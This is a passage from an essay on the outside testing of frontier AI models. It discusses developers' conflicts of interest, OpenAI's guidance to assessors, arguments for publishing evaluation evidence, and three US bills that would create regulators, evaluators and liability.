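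The first argument for outside control is that developers have a conflict of interest. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR studied it, and a finding that delays a release costs any developer money. A company that sets the scope of testing can avoid bad news without suppressing it, by choosing a scope in which it is unlikely to appear. The company may do this unintentionally, since staff who have overlooked an ability will also leave it out of the instructions they write for outside testers.

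OpenAI's guidance illustrates how much a developer can shape outside testing before it starts. In September 2026 the company published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the company time to fix faults before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is normal in computer security, where it protects users when attackers could exploit a published flaw. It is harder to defend when assessors find that a model has a dangerous ability, because there may be no quick fix and the public may need to know.

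There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so Ajeya Cotra, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), worries that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". She argues that the evidence itself should be public, because the field cannot develop standards from private judgements. This is a good argument against relying on a single trusted assessor. Full publication would expose some dangerous and commercially valuable details, but it would let uninvited researchers notice what both the developer and its assessors had missed.

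Under a sensible division of work, developers would supply leads and protect secrets, and assessors would decide how to spend at least part of their time. Each report would list the requests the company refused, as Transluce plans to do. METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to this, but Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement, which is voluntary.

### What the bills in Congress would change

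Three major proposals before the US Congress would reduce that dependence on companies' consent. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that none had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have less to judge a model against. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A tester's findings would then carry more weight, because the developer could not decide alone to accept a risk and release the model. But the requirement would not cover the company's internal use of the model before release.

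The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, deals more directly with internal use. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so developers would no longer decide whether to admit them. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Liability would give companies a financial reason to look for abilities that aren't on any list, since a court might not accept as a defense that a harm fell outside the agreed tests.

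Even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until mid-2028. Until then, outsiders will mostly depend on developers for permission to examine their models.
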